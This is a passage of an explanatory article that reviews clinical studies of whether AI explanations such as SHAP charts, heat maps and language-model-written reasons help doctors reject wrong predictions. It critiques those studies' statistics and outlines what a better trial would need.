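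Nagendran and colleagues write that explanations are supposed to protect patients by letting a doctor notice something wrong in the explanation for an unsafe recommendation and reject the advice. In their study, physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. The increase for the explanations was small, from about 75 fixations each to 94, and the study had too few physicians to tell whether it was real.

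The final doses of the blood-pressure drug differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 for the safe ones. This suggests that physicians often rejected the unsafe advice. For fluid, the average differences were similar, at 155 and 171 millilitres an hour. Every recommendation came with explanations, so we can't tell how many unsafe doses the physicians would have accepted without them.

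The explanations also had little chance of helping physicians spot unsafe advice, because they were the same for a given patient whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest a better experiment, which would pair both safe and unsafe advice with good, poor or no explanations.

They also cite an experiment in which people outside medicine followed AI advice more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor. If doctors behave the same way, they may take the mere presence of a chart as a sign of the prediction's quality.

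### Estimating the age of a pregnancy

In the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of pregnancies in three stages of 65 images each. They first worked alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanations, which were not SHAP charts, matched parts of the scan to parts of images the model had learned from, so a clinician could see, for example, that a scan resembled one from week 30.

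| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The model's estimates clearly helped. The further improvements with explanations were not statistically significant, and the increase in appropriate reliance was about two more images out of 65 for each clinician. Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice could also have contributed. However, the researchers used a test designed for two separate groups, although the same ten clinicians took part throughout. A paired test, which compares each clinician's results between stages, might have detected a smaller effect.

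The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it every time. With explanations, they were about twice as likely to ignore the model when it was closer to the truth as to follow it when it was further away. An explanation that only made them more suspicious of the model would have led them to ignore more of its better predictions.

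Individual clinicians differed widely, which the averages don't show. One agreed with the model on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with every estimate in both stages, so the explanations can't have led them to reject any errors. Some clinicians became less accurate when they saw explanations.

Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as their age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped had generally reduced their errors (the correlation between rated helpfulness and change in error was −0.74). This conflicts with the 2023 prescribing study, in which such opinions were a poor guide to behaviour. Because only ten people took part, the result is weak evidence that clinicians can tell when an explanation is helping them.

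### Skin conditions and persuasive text

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians, in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics. The detailed figures below come from the preprint.

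The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the model's prediction and confidence alone, or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or written reasons from a language model. The study did not use SHAP or patient records. The researchers gave the language model the image and the diagnosis model's answer and instructed it to give reasons for that answer, so it produced reasons for wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. When the diagnosis model misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, for example, the text gave the mole's mismatched halves as a reason.

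Members of the public had to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 images. The model was right about ten of them. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed by after they saw the model's answer.

| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
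| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each explanation made correct predictions more helpful and wrong ones more harmful, and written reasons had the largest effect in both directions. Written reasons were better overall than the prediction alone only because the model was usually right. If these effects stayed the same for a less accurate model, written reasons would be better only when the model was right more than about 58% of the time. This kind of explanation does not help people judge how accurate the model is.

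The physicians had the harder task of naming the condition in each image, with up to three possibilities in order of likelihood. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without help and about 33% with the model's answer. When the model was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the model's errors.

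That may be true, but the physicians' accuracy was already so low that wrong advice could not reduce it much. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis of eczema with the model's wrong diagnosis of Lyme disease would have scored the same. The physicians also seem to have resisted good advice. The model was right about roughly 79% of the images, but physicians put the correct condition first for only 33%. Their top three choices included the correct condition about 60% of the time, so many may have listed the model's answer second or third instead of first.

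Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article about the published study, reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. The preprint supports this for their first choice, but the difference between the prediction alone and written reasons could be due to chance (p = 0.268). For their top three choices, clinicians did slightly better with heat maps.

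| Improvement in physicians' accuracy (percentage points) | First choice | Top three |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| With heat map | – | +48.8 |
| With similar images | – | +43.8 |
| With written reasons | +17.7 | +36.9 |

The preprint therefore provides no good evidence that explanations made physicians more accurate, and only weak evidence that written reasons made them less accurate. The published analysis may differ in some details.

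Written reasons did seem to help physicians judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 for physicians who saw them, compared with 0.08 without the model. This could matter because a doctor who feels unsure of a wrong diagnosis is more likely to ask a specialist.

### Studies in which explanations helped

Reviews of the wider literature are more favourable. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025. Fifty-three dealt with explanations or displays of the model's confidence. Of these, 38 reported benefits, such as better diagnoses, and 22 found problems, such as over-reliance or extra mental effort. At least seven studies found both, since the two counts add up to 60.

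The 38 positive studies don't show that explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions. Some measured whether people found the model easier to interpret, and some concerned confidence scores, which can show a doctor that a prediction is doubtful without explaining it. Overall accuracy could also improve because doctors accepted more correct predictions, as in the example of the 100 patients. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, a sound model's predictions raised accuracy more when heat maps explained them, but the heat maps did little to protect clinicians from the biased models.

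One study in the review did vary whether the advice was right or wrong. Clinicians performed better with explanations when acceptance of right advice and rejection of wrong advice were counted together. Strong and colleagues combine the two in their summary, so the improvement might have come mostly from clinicians accepting more of the right advice. They also list the study among three in which reliance was associated with over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

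Other comparisons have found that explanations affect clinicians' confidence more than their decisions. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians more confident than ordinary AI support did, but no more accurate. That is a problem if their confidence also rises when the model is wrong.

Much of the research doesn't test explanations with clinicians. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a review of 37 studies that applied explainable AI to images of skin cancer. Only three of them measured how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

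### When clinicians open an explanation

In most of these experiments, the explanation appeared on the screen automatically. In a hospital, a doctor may have to click to see it, and often won't. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 clinicians at an HIV service in South Carolina, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and social workers. The clinicians tried a mock-up of a tool that estimates the risk that a patient's treatment will stop controlling the virus and uses LIME to explain the estimate. The data came from patient records, but the study didn't use SHAP or measure whether anyone caught an error.

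One participant said they would open an explanation only if the model's risk estimate differed from their own impression. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a general pattern in how clinicians use explanations, but the evidence is what people said they would do, and the tool wasn't running a live model.

Doctors who open the SHAP chart only when they disagree with the model save time and focus on the predictions most worth checking. If a doctor correctly thinks a patient is at low risk and the model predicts a high risk, the chart might show that the prediction relied on an out-of-date test result. But the doctor will never open the chart when both are wrong in the same way. For example, a patient may have lost their home and stopped collecting their medicine, without the doctor knowing or the model's data including it. The doctor's estimate and the model's prediction might then both be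 low, and the doctor would take the matching prediction as confirmation.

A doctor may also disagree with a correct prediction, in which case a good explanation should persuade the doctor to reconsider. The same chart therefore has to help doctors accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones, which is difficult if its design and wording convey the same confidence in both cases.

Two other participants, both prescribers, hoped a breakdown of the risk would show them what to do next, such as arranging transport or housing. One wanted more detail on how the tool calculated the risk, while the participant who would look at an explanation only after a disagreement had little interest in the weight of each factor. A doctor who uses an explanation to choose an intervention may not be checking whether the prediction is right, and may mistake a factor's contribution to the prediction for a cause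 of the outcome.

Rahman and colleagues interviewed Australian intensive-care staff, who would often have checked the patient instead of the explanation. That may be the better habit, since an examination can reveal something that isn't in the model's data.

### Making a judgement first

Clinicians who see the model's prediction before forming their own opinion may never notice that they would have disagreed with it. People also tend to stay close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. An obvious remedy is to ask clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the prediction.

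Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to one of two orders. Some first diagnosed each image without the model, then saw its answer and could change their minds. The others saw the model's answer from the start, then reconsidered after it disappeared. The two groups' final diagnoses were about equally accurate, among both the public and the physicians.

The preprint's abstract nevertheless says that seeing the model's answer first led to worse results when it was wrong. The evidence for this is thin. Among the public, seeing the answer first increased the share of "deferential" people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw written reasons. The 153 physicians were divided among eight versions of the experiment, with about 19 in each, so that difference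 is roughly four people.

The measure of deference is also flawed. The researchers counted people as deferential if they misjudged every image that the model misjudged. A physician who ignored the model but was right about only 10% of images would have an 81% chance of misjudging two such images and being counted as deferential. This also weakens Zewe's report that the most deferential people were the worst at the task without help, because people who are bad at the task are more likely to meet the definition whether or not they defer to the model.

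The researchers still recommend, with good reason, that clinicians make their own estimate before seeing the model's. This adds little burden when the decision isn't urgent, and it gives clinicians a chance to notice when they disagree with the model. It also produces a record of their first estimate, which a hospital could use to check whether clinicians improve their estimates after seeing the model's or just move closer to it.

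People who make their own judgment before seeing a model's prediction can still be misled when it is wrong. Members of the public who had already made a diagnosis could abandon a correct one when the model contradicted them. In a busy clinic, people may also enter an arbitrary number as their estimate just to reach the next screen.

### What remains untested for SHAP

To show that SHAP charts help clinicians reject wrong predictions, an experiment would need to compare the same advice with and without the chart and report results separately for right and wrong predictions. No experiment with patient records fully meets these requirements.

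| Experiment | Explanation | Compared with the same advice unexplained? | Results separate for right and wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood orders before surgery | SHAP chart | Yes | No |
| Bergomi and colleagues, COVID-19 | SHAP chart and two others | No | No, though half of the predictions were wrong |
| Intensive-care prescribing, 2023 | Feature importance | Yes | No |
| Laxar and colleagues | Made-up feature importance | Yes | No |
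| Nagendran and colleagues, eye tracking | Feature importance and three others | No | Yes |

Jacobs and colleagues studied wrong advice, as did the researchers who used medical images, but their results may not apply to SHAP charts. These charts show named features and their values, which could make some errors easier to spot. If someone types a lactate of 40 instead of 4.0, a waterfall plot might show the impossible value next to the longest bar.

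Charts are less likely to help with other kinds of error. When the model lacks a relevant fact, such as a recent seizure, the doctor has to know the fact and realise that it matters. When the model has learned the wrong weight for a familiar risk factor, the chart may look normal. A good experiment would include all three kinds of error in realistic proportions. Otherwise, researchers could largely determine the result by choosing errors that are easy or hard to see.

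Such a study would also need many patients. Suppose doctors accept 60% of wrong predictions without charts, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% with them. They would need about 385 wrong predictions in each group. If 15% of the model's predictions are wrong, each group would need nearly 2,600 patients, and more if each doctor sees many of them. Researchers usually reduce the number of patients needed by including extra errors, as in the eye-tracking experiment and the study by Bergomi and colleagues. Doctors who meet errors unusually often, or have been warned to expect them, are probably more alert than they would be on an ordinary ward.

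Most clinical models predict a risk, which one patient's outcome can't prove right or wrong. A trial in routine care could record doctors' own risk estimates before and after they see the prediction, with or without a SHAP chart. The Brier score would then measure how closely both estimates matched patients' outcomes. If the charts help doctors judge when to follow the model, the final estimates should be more accurate in the group that sees them, especially at hospitals or for patient groups where the model is badly calibrated.

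Such a trial would also have to last longer than the experiments so far. In a single session, the Vienna physicians spent a median of 198 seconds on their first patient and 152 on their last. Over months, doctors might learn which predictions to distrust, or they might stop opening the charts. Strong and colleagues found that few studies of any kind measured how AI advice affected patients' outcomes.
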